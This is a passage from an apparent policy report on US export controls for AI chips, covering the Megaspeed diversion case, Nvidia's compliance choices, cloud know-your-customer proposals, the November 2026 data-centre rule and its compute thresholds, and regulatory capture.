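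Teter runs Nvidia's lobbying as well as its legal and compliance work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). The executive who decides whether a customer is too risky therefore also represents Nvidia's commercial interests in Washington. Teter did order the block, and the dual role isn't evidence of bad faith. But a compliance officer with no lobbying role would find it easier to give the government bad news about a large customer.

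### Who had the duty to act

US export rules forbid companies from shipping controlled goods when they know the goods are going to a prohibited user, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge. Without such knowledge, Nvidia faced few legal barriers to selling to a Singapore buyer such as Megaspeed in 2025, because BIS was not enforcing its worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Nvidia had to notice warning signs, but only the government could respond to a suspicion by imposing a rule on every seller.

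| Actor | What it had to go on | What it could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Suspicious activity from 2024, a request for Nvidia's sales records, its own inspection | Send an "is informed" letter, or list Megaspeed and so bind every seller | Listed Megaspeed in November 2026 |
| Nvidia | Megaspeed's revenue and ownership, the unopened boxes, the government's request | Refuse its own sales and warn its computer makers | Blocked Megaspeed in 2025, possibly without warning the computer makers |
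| Server makers and resellers | Their own orders and delivery addresses | Refuse to deliver finished servers | No duty specific to Megaspeed until the listing |

Commerce had more information than Nvidia and much wider powers. It can send an "is informed" letter quickly and without making it public, so these letters suit cases where officials have strong suspicions but not enough evidence for a published rule. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked Lutnick for a list of every such letter since January 2025.

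Investigators often have a good reason not to warn a seller, since the suspect may hear of it and hide the evidence. That could explain their silence before June 2025, but it is much less convincing afterwards. By then BIS agents had visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, so Megaspeed knew about the investigation while other sellers had no official warning.

Nvidia may also have known about the suspicions for longer than its account of the block implies. If the records request of late 2024 went to Nvidia, the company had about six months' notice before it stopped selling. A records request is not an accusation, because investigators also collect evidence about innocent companies. Still, banks generally treat a subpoena about a customer as a reason to re-examine the customer, and a chip seller could do the same.

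### Nvidia's contact with the investigators

The most serious allegation in the case is that Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, contacted the investigators in August 2025, after the block, and told them he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this from the New York Times, which cited unnamed officials. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker.

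Teter has confirmed part of this. In 2025 he learned of a meeting at which Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives discussed Singapore's investigation with Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed. He understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. When he asked them about the case, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

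In all the accounts, Nvidia's lawyer approached the investigators about a customer, but it is unclear whether this changed anything. The case moved to the Justice Department, which had asked for it, according to the same newspaper report. To a Commerce investigator, losing the case to another department could look much like being told to stop. According to the joint statement of November 2026, the Justice Department took the lead at some point after the June inspection, which fits either version.

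A bank that reports a suspicious customer may not tip off the customer about the report. Chip sellers have no general duty to file such reports, so they face no equivalent ban. Nvidia's executives could meet a customer under investigation to discuss the investigation, and nobody has shown that they broke any law by doing so. But a government that wants chip companies to report suspicions would have to restrict such meetings, or the companies' best customers would soon learn what the reports contained.

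### Why the listing took so long

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department on 13 November 2026. He told CNBC that his own department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises his position as being that only Commerce could impose the restrictions.

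The week before, Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a White House meeting. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the list and that Lutnick promised to look into it. Its unnamed sources claim that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick and his advisers to act since autumn 2025. They also say Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts because he feared escalating the trade war with China.

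These sources are on one side of the dispute, and the joint statement gives the other, crediting the investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick. The length of the delay is the same on either account. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and listed it in November 2026, ten days after Bessent's interview. The timing suggests that public pressure prompted the listing more than any new step in the investigation did.

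Commerce formally shares the decision with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, through the End-User Review Committee, which makes additions to the Entity List. If Bessent is right, several of these departments wanted the listing but did not get it. Control over drafting and timing seems to have mattered more than the number of departments in favour.

If Lutnick held back to protect trade talks, that would be capture by the government. Avoiding interference with the criminal investigation would be a better reason, as would honest doubt about the evidence. The delay also shows a weakness of relying on a single authority. A foreign bank that worries regulators in New York may also face questions from regulators in Frankfurt or London, but only one department could put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

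### What a seller gains by not asking

Suppose a seller with a gross margin of 70%, about the level of Nvidia's, receives a $100 million order for accelerators from a customer it has doubts about. Refusing the order costs the seller $70 million in profit. If it accepts and the government later proves a violation, the fine can reach twice the value of the sale, or $200 million. Refusing is the more profitable choice only if the chance of that fine is above 70/200, or 35%.

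Few sellers would expect odds that bad. For a seller to be fined, the chips would have to be diverted, investigators would have to find them, and the government would have to show that the seller knew or deliberately avoided knowing. If each of these has a 50% chance, the chance of a fine is 12.5%. The seller can also affect how easily the government proves knowledge. A company that asks detailed questions and sells anyway leaves a written record of its doubts, so it is safer to stay ignorant, as CompuServe did, as long as the ignorance does not look deliberate.

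The result changes when customers are queuing for chips. If the seller can sell the same accelerators to another buyer after a short delay that costs it $1 million, a 0.5% chance of the fine is enough to make refusal worthwhile. Nvidia has sold into a severe shortage for much of the AI boom, so turning Megaspeed away may have cost it little. The money from one order therefore doesn't explain a weak customer review on its own. A growing customer may be worth more than one order, and a sales team may not get credit if the chips go to another buyer.

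A government can change these numbers by raising the fine, which is simple but has little effect if violations are hard to prove. It can also require companies to ask particular questions and keep particular records, so that ignorance is no longer a defence. This worked on American banks after 1985. For chip sellers, the closest equivalent would be a fine for failing to check, whether or not the chips were diverted.

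### Server makers and resellers

Nvidia's block stopped its own sales to Megaspeed, but Teter indicated that the company may not have passed the block on to the computer makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. If it did not, Megaspeed could still have ordered Nvidia's chips inside another company's servers, from a seller with no reason to refuse. That possibility is not evidence that Megaspeed did so, but the route would resemble the way Danske's Estonian branch kept its access to dollars in 2013.

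After Nvidia, the chain widens from one dominant firm to many server makers and resellers. Suppose a blocked customer can approach ten of them, and each has a 5% chance of not checking properly. The chance that at least one will supply the customer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If Nvidia sends all ten its block list and makes compliance a condition of supply, each firm's chance of not checking properly might fall to 1%, and the chance that at least one supplies the customer to about 10%. Nvidia could insist on this, as American Express does with debt collectors, because a server maker that lost access to Nvidia's chips would struggle to replace them.

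A block list also has to contain the right names. The seven companies that BIS listed are:

- Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore
- PT Megaspeed International, MSFusion and Speedmatrix in Malaysia
- Megaspeed (Thailand) in Thailand

A reseller that searched its orders for "Megaspeed" would find three of the seven. Nvidia blocked Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, but Huang could not tell the House committees whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, a link that its name does not show. Washington's suspended rule on part-owned companies would help close this gap, but each reseller would still have to find out who owns its customers.

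Server makers have less to gain from a doubtful sale than Nvidia because their margins are much thinner. If a server maker earns 10% on the $100 million order, refusing costs it $10 million, and a 5% chance of the maximum fine is enough to make refusing worthwhile. Server makers also have less money to spend on checks, and a small reseller may have no compliance staff. Small resellers are harder to deter because their owners can close a company that has few assets and start another.

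The government has mostly used criminal law at this level. In their joint statement, the Justice and Commerce departments said 17 defendants had been charged in six separate investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. These are charges rather than convictions, and the departments published the figures while defending their record, but six separate investigations suggest that diversion isn't limited to a single customer. Senator Scott has ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer, a large maker of Nvidia-based servers.

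Prosecutors can charge the people who organise a diversion but have more trouble with companies that failed to notice it. A criminal case requires proof of what somebody knew, and each extra sale between Nvidia and the final user adds another company that can plausibly claim it knew nothing.

### How many chips have gone astray

The criminal cases give a rough idea of scale. "Billions" means at least $2 billion, which would buy 40,000 to 67,000 accelerators at $30,000 to $50,000 each, including each one's share of the server. The whole trade could be smaller or larger, because some of the alleged shipments may never have arrived and other smugglers have presumably escaped notice.

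The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is a little over a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's Ascend shipments that year. Smuggling hardly matters to China's total computing power if the low end of the think tank's range is right, but a number near the high end would mean the controls are failing badly.

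Court cases give details about particular shipments, but only those that investigators happen to find. An estimate for the whole country is meant to include the shipments they missed, so it relies on judgement where there are no records.

A better method would compare the number of accelerators sold with the number in use. If companies in one country bought 100,000 accelerators and inspectors found 85,000 running, the companies would have to account for the other 15,000. Some might be spare parts, some broken and some still waiting for electricity. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without sales figures from Nvidia and the server makers and access to the machines in the data centres. Repeating it every year would show whether the gap was growing.

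### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has responded with Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps identify where its chips are. Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling, and had created new posts for compliance and national security oversight.

Nvidia's large market share is an advantage because one company can design a single system for most of the world's accelerators, whereas ten thousand banks each had to build or buy their own software for monitoring payments. If the system works, Nvidia would continue to receive information about its chips long after selling them, when sellers of physical products have usually lost track of them.

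But software can report a chip's location only while the chip is running and able to communicate. A server in an unopened box sends nothing, and unopened boxes made Nvidia suspicious of Megaspeed. A server may also send nothing for innocent reasons, such as being in storage, under repair or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security, so someone still has to visit and check.

The system also depends on the customer's cooperation. If running it is voluntary, most of the data will come from honest customers, and a refusal will prove little. Nvidia could make it a condition of sale or of technical support. That would be easier for new chips than for those already installed, and easier in the United States than in countries whose governments don't want an American company to record the locations of their data centres. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect would then apply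 to hardware, and foreign buyers might respond as European governments did over SWIFT, by trying to move their business where the US government can't monitor it.

If only Nvidia receives an alert, the decision about how to respond stays with a company that profits from the customer, as it did with the unopened boxes. BIS could require Nvidia to report any large group of chips that goes missing and does not reappear within a set time. Teter's answer about 50 chips shows why a rule should set how many chips count as a large group.

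Finally, a chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators that never leave a data centre in Singapore, and all of them would pass a location check.

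## Clouds and data centres: from voluntary checks to the rule of November 2026

The company that runs a data centre knows which customers are renting its chips, because it bills them. It deals with the same customers for months or years, as a bank does, and meters their use hour by hour. Egan and Heim base much of their case for checks at this layer on the cloud provider's power to cut off a customer's access at any time, since a seller cannot take back an accelerator it has shipped.

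In one respect, cloud providers know less about their customers' activity than banks do. A payment message names the sender and receiver. A cloud provider can normally see how many chips a customer uses, for how long and in what kind of network, but not what the chips are computing. Customers expect this privacy, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the data. Cutting off service also affects only future use. Unlike a bank, which can freeze money in mid-transfer, a cloud provider cannot retrieve a finished model the customer has already downloaded.

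### The clouds outside the top five

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a regulator that supervised these five companies would cover most of it.

Customers who want to avoid those five have a growing number of alternatives. Newer AI clouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale rent out little besides accelerators. Nscale, a British company founded in 2024, signed a $45 billion computing deal in August 2026 with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The two were discussing another deal of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. For comparison, the world's clouds together took in $119 billion in the last quarter of 2025, although Nscale's contract presumably runs for years.

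Developers are also building data centres for their own use. xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its models in its own facilities around Memphis, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York. No outside provider checks this in-house computing. Egan and Heim would leave room to cover it, but they think the government would probably need a new executive order to do so.

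The newcomers had not reduced the five companies' share of AI computing power by the end of 2025. But market share is a poor guide to how many firms need supervising, because an evader needs only one cloud provider with lax checks. Even a provider far too small to appear in the market figures can have enough computing power to train a capable model. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run in 2023. Only a minority of them held AI chips, but the number of places to supervise is still closer to the number of banks in a mid-sized country than to the 42 participants in CHIPS.

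### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government should make clouds identify any customer who rents enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They would measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × seconds of use

A cloud provider already counts chip-hours to bill its customers, so it can do this sum without looking at their data. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the total computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and then 80% of the threshold, and would have to complete its checks before the customer crossed it or end the service. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding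 ways to train equally good models with less computing.

The checks come from banking. The cloud provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation and list of directors, and identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. It would ask what the computing power is for and, if the customer sublets it, who the real users are. Later it would watch for changes, such as chip activity that looked like a training run from a customer that had said it would only run a finished model.

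Cloud providers would have to report customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government would define. The signs Egan and Heim suggest include a place on the Entity List, strong ties to a country of concern, an order for far more computing power than leading models need, and an unclear source of funds. The last of these would have counted against a company like Megaspeed, whose lack of revenue did not trouble Nvidia's reviewers.

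A customer could avoid the threshold by splitting a training run among several clouds, much as bank customers split up cash deposits. If each of three clouds supplied a third of the computing power, none would see a run large enough to report. To detect it, they would have to share customers' names and orders, which American antitrust law may restrict because competitors could use that information to divide up the market. Egan and Heim ask for guidance that would let clouds share it, or a law that protects the practice. They point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats.

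They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This would identify a customer who used one name everywhere, but not one who set up a different shell company for each cloud. A government office could do the matching instead, as financial intelligence units do with reports from banks, so the cloud companies would not need to exchange anything.

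The scheme looked cheap because its threshold was high. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and in 2023 only a few models had used as much computing power. American financial institutions, by comparison, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. But Egan and Heim expected training runs to double in size every six to twelve months. Even if they doubled only once a year, a developer that used an eighth of the threshold in 2023 would reach it in 2026.

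Egan and Heim saw a risk of regulatory capture, since cloud providers would understand the technology much better than a new government unit would. They recommended outside experts, spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers and penalties large enough to deter violations. Microsoft had called for know-your-customer checks, which gave the idea some support in the industry, but a company of Microsoft's size can absorb the cost more easily than a new cloud provider can.

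### Checks that stayed voluntary

Until November 2026, American export rules covered chips but not computing capacity supplied through a cloud. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not apply to this service, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide. Since November 2023, however, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS repeated this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. A Chinese company therefore could not put 1,000 H100s (Nvidia accelerators of the 2022 generation) in its own building in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent the same chips there from a Malaysian company without one.

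The Commerce Department had tried to introduce identity checks by another route. In January 2021 President Trump ordered it to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, to keep foreign hackers from renting servers anonymously. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out the order. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify each foreign customer and its owners, and to report any that trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted accounts from a particular country or person, much as the Treasury can bar a foreign bank from holding accounts with American banks.

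The duty to report training runs came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The 2021 order stayed in place, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule under it. Cloud providers still had to obey sanctions law, but otherwise decided for themselves how much to ask their customers.

In August 2024, Reuters reported that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, based on more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account, bought through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. The account gave it access to A100 and H100 accelerators, which Nvidia could not sell to China. The law did not forbid such a sale, and Amazon said it complied with the law.

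Like TSMC with Sophgo, Amazon sold to a company that was acting for somebody else. The university disclosed the purchase in its tender documents, so anyone who looked them up could have found the real user. The people who discovered the arrangement had no duty to look for it, as was also true of the Ascend dies and the false accounts in Tallinn.

### What the new rule covers

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (15 C.F.R. 744.24). The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

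"Knowledge" again includes deliberately avoiding the facts, as well as being aware that something is highly probable. A server maker would find it hard to plead ignorance if it delivered 2,000 accelerators to an unknown start-up in Johor after reading in the press that the start-up's only client was a Chinese AI developer.

The ownership test depends on where a company and its parents are headquartered. It covers the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company, no matter how many holding companies lie between them. A start-up that moves from Shanghai to Singapore and has no Chinese parent would fall outside the test on paper, unless somebody in China still controls it indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to Megaspeed.

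The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS does not consider these a comparable security threat. But recommenders run on the same accelerators as language models. A customer could rent 5,000 chips for its shopping app and also use them to train something else. A cloud provider that cannot see what its chips are computing would have only indirect evidence of this, such as how the chips exchange data.

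### Twelve million TPP in chips

Computing power becomes "significant" above 12 million total processing performance, added up over all the chips involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,830:

12,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

The table applies the same calculation to newer Nvidia systems, which come in racks of 72 chips. It uses Nvidia's published peak speeds and leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that doubles some of the advertised figures but does not count towards TPP.

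| Accelerator | Trillions of operations a second | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | about 15,830 | 758 | sold in servers of 8 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 10,000 (4-bit) | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Rubin | 35,000 to 50,000 (4-bit) | 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 86 | about 1 |

Nvidia gives two peak speeds for Rubin, one for training and a higher one for running finished models. A single rack falls just short of the limit or exceeds it, depending on which speed counts.

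If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 758 of them draw roughly one megawatt. That is a tenth of the capacity Egan and Heim thought a large training run required, so the rule could reach many more data centres than the 335 to 1,325 they estimated.

The two limits also differ in that Egan and Heim count the total computing a customer has used over time, whereas the rule's limit applies to how much is available to the customer at once. Suppose training uses 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a week is far over the rule's limit but does only about 2% of GPT-4's total computing. A customer that keeps 700 H100s for three years exceeds that total without ever crossing the rule's limit.

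Shenzhen University would have been under both. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, its $28,000 would rent one eight-chip server for about a month, and such a server has about 1% of the TPP the rule allows. Of the measures described here, only the abandoned customer-identification rule would have applied to an account that small.

The effect of the limit depends on whether a data centre has to add its Chinese customers together. Ten companies with 100 H100s each would exceed it combined, but each alone would be far below it. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies" and Wiley in terms of "an entity". Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way the rule adds up computing power among the main issues for industry to raise in its comments.

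### Linked data centres

The rule adds together a customer's chips in "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they function as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two such sites. Suppose a Norwegian cloud rents a Chinese company 500 H100s near Oslo and another 400 near Bergen. The Oslo site comes to 7.9 million TPP and the Bergen site to 6.3 million, both under the limit. If the cloud runs them as one system, the total is 14.2 million and the rule applies.

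Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect sites in different regions. A rule that counted each building separately would therefore have been outdated from the start.

Under this definition, a company cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting training across sites. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and the connection they need makes the sites linked. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can serve its own users independently. A Chinese company could serve customers from ten unconnected sites with 700 H100s each, provided that other Chinese customers do not push any of those data centres over the limit.

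The definition is harder to apply when the sites belong to competitors. If a customer rents 700 chips from each of five cloud providers and connects them with its own software, each provider receives an order below the limit, and only the customer knows that the chips form one system. The providers would again need to share information to detect this, and nobody has yet settled how far antitrust law allows them to do so.

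Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest. As the firm describes the rule, the licence requirement covers chips going into a data centre, not only those the Chinese customer will use. A data centre with 20,000 accelerators that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company could therefore delay its own future chip deliveries. Separation would solve this problem and make supervision easier, since inspectors would know which buildings to visit.

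### Whom the rule binds

The rule regulates exports, re-exports and transfers of chips. It does not directly forbid renting out computing power, so who needs the licence depends on how the customer got access to the chips.

| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| A supplier sends chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies above the limit | The supplier |
| A data centre starts such a service after it has received its chips | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer |
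| A data centre was already providing the service before 19 November 2026 | The data centre, by 17 February 2027 |
| A data centre serves Chinese companies below the limit | Nobody, under this provision |

Much of the rule's reach comes from the second row, because under export law a change in how somebody uses a controlled item abroad can count as a new transfer even if the item does not move. A data centre in Oslo that bought its H100s for Norwegian customers and later rents 900 of them to a Chinese company therefore needs a licence. The same applies to someone who bought the chips second-hand. Export rules normally disregard a small share of controlled American content in a foreign product, but this provision does not, so building American chips into a foreign server does not avoid the licence requirement.

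A supplier usually cannot find out by itself who will rent the chips. Nvidia or a server maker can ask the data centre for its customer list, ask how its contracts deal with subletting, and refuse to ship if the answers are poor. After delivery, only the data centre can tell whether a customer has gone from renting 600 chips to 900, whether a reseller has brought in a new customer, or whether a customer has changed owners.

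BIS expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership, as part of complying with the rule. This is narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme, which would apply to every customer above its threshold, from any country, and would have high-risk customers reported to the government. The November rule requires a cloud provider to find out whether a large customer is Chinese, but requires nothing of it if the customer is a reckless developer from Canada.

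The main threat to a foreign data centre is "future export restrictions". This threat works much like the Treasury's threat to cut a foreign bank off from the dollar. A customer renting 758 H100s at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour brings in about $17 million a year. A cloud provider that lost access to new American accelerators would soon fall behind its rivals, so that customer is hardly worth the risk if detection is at all likely. The threat is weaker against an operator set up to serve one Chinese client, because it may never have planned to buy more chips.

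Existing services had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. If BIS has not granted it by then, the data centre has to stop the service or risk the restrictions, even if it applied in time. Some shipments already on their way on 19 November could still arrive without the new licence until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's work.

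### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to most recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if they have no Chinese customers. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

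*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate of how much has leaked. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million H100s. The paper comes from SemiAnalysis, which has a commercial model for tracking where AI chips go. The Center for a New American Security's median estimate was 140,000 chips, but that was for 2024 alone, while the SemiAnalysis figure seems to be a running total. If the SemiAnalysis figure is even half right, a licence requirement for the likely transit countries is easy to justify.

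Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the government gets regular reports on the shipments, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence if the shipments are reported, while a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for one. The difference has a security reason, because American prosecutors can reach Amazon more easily, but it also gives the largest cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. The exemption does not extend to the data-centre provision, so a supplier would still need a licence for chips that it knew Amazon would use in Malaysia to serve Chinese companies above the limit.

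Suppliers reacted quickly. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes suppliers and investors as "putting the brakes on anything related to China".

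Some of this is legal compliance, since nobody may ship without a licence and few companies could have obtained one in two weeks. The frozen loans look more like the de-risking that followed FATF listings. A lender doesn't need a licence to finance a data centre in Thailand, but it may decide that a borrower who can't be sure of getting chips is no longer worth the effort. A law-abiding Thai cloud company would then lose its funding along with the front companies.

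### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which was unusual. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement came three days after Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed.

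This is some evidence that the Commerce Department cannot block every rule by controlling the drafting, at least when the White House wants one. But BIS still has to process the licences and judge whether a data centre's checks were good enough, using a text that other people designed. If the rule turns out badly, each agency can blame another. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on a 2018 export-control law that lets it act without prior notice, so the public had no chance to find mistakes in advance.

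### Objections and replies

Some critics consider the rule unfair to companies that followed the old one. The Wall Street Journal had described huge Malaysian data centres as a back door for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, a personal newsletter, answers that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen for good reasons. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the 2023 requirement for chips sold to Chinese companies abroad. Parekh has the stronger argument about the law as it stood, since BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 left rented computing outside its rules. Morrison Foerster also calls the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". This suggests that companies which relied on those opinions deserve more than 90 days, even if the government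 was right to change course.

Other objections concern American interests. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 against a complete ban on Chinese access to clouds, which members of Congress were then considering. They expected that American clouds and chipmakers would lose customers, while China would put all its effort into its own technology or find computing elsewhere. An American cloud can also meter and stop a Chinese developer's use of its service. Patel and colleagues, who support some restrictions, warned shortly before the rule appeared that badly designed ones damage American interests. They were criticizing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed.

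The rule's defenders can reply that it is not a complete ban, since it does not cover smaller customers and allows licences for larger ones. The strength of that reply depends on how many licences BIS grants, which nobody could know by early December. The argument about visibility is also stronger for a data centre that Microsoft runs than for a locally owned one in Johor, which had no duty to tell the US government anything about its customers.

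The security concern is that Chinese developers will adapt. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models in China and run them on rented chips abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If a million restricted chips are already in China, developers can train on those, and they can run the models across small sites that stay under the limit. The rule's stated aim, however, is to hinder the training of advanced models, and developers who have to use smuggled and domestic chips would probably train more slowly and at higher cost.

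A larger gap may be inside the United States. Export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country, and BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers". The provision therefore does not seem to cover a data centre in Virginia that bought its accelerators from an American supplier and rents 5,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to remote access, whether the chips are in Virginia or Johor.

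## Nvidia's licences for China and the evidence of capture

The November 2026 rule limits how many American accelerators a Chinese company can rent abroad, but the US government had already licensed far more for direct sale to Chinese companies. It approved exports of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Nvidia wanted these sales, and Jensen Huang personally settled the terms with President Trump. That could be capture, or Nvidia may have persuaded the government with good arguments.

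### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, treat the steering of regulation as capture only if it happens repeatedly or consistently, and through the industry's own intent and action. They would ask anyone who alleges it to provide:

1. a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
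3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Proving capture takes more than showing that an industry benefited from a regulation or had a motive to influence it. Almost any regulation moves money around, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so someone who looks for winners will find them. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make the commission useful to them. His letter shows only what he expected to happen, though scholars have quoted it as proof of capture ever since. Carpenter and Moss doubt the causal evidence even for their best American example, the board that once controlled which airlines could enter the market.

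*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a New Rambler review of Carpenter and Moss's book, highlights the book's complaint that most people who allege capture never try to establish the cause rigorously. By the book's standard, lobbying that gives officials accurate information and improves a policy is not capture. Sincere but self-serving advice is harder to classify. Officials who spend years with an industry may come to see problems as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the result harms the public and the companies set out to achieve it.

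Any capture by Nvidia would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens a rule or its enforcement. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good.

For chip exports, a model of the public interest can start from the purpose of the controls, which Morrison Foerster describes as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain to develop and run leading AI models. On that model, a change serves the public if it reduces China's access to advanced computing without unacceptable harm to the United States and its allies. Supporters of the sales have a rival model, in which the United States is safer if Chinese developers depend on American chips. Both models meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that a model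 of the public interest be open to disproof.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

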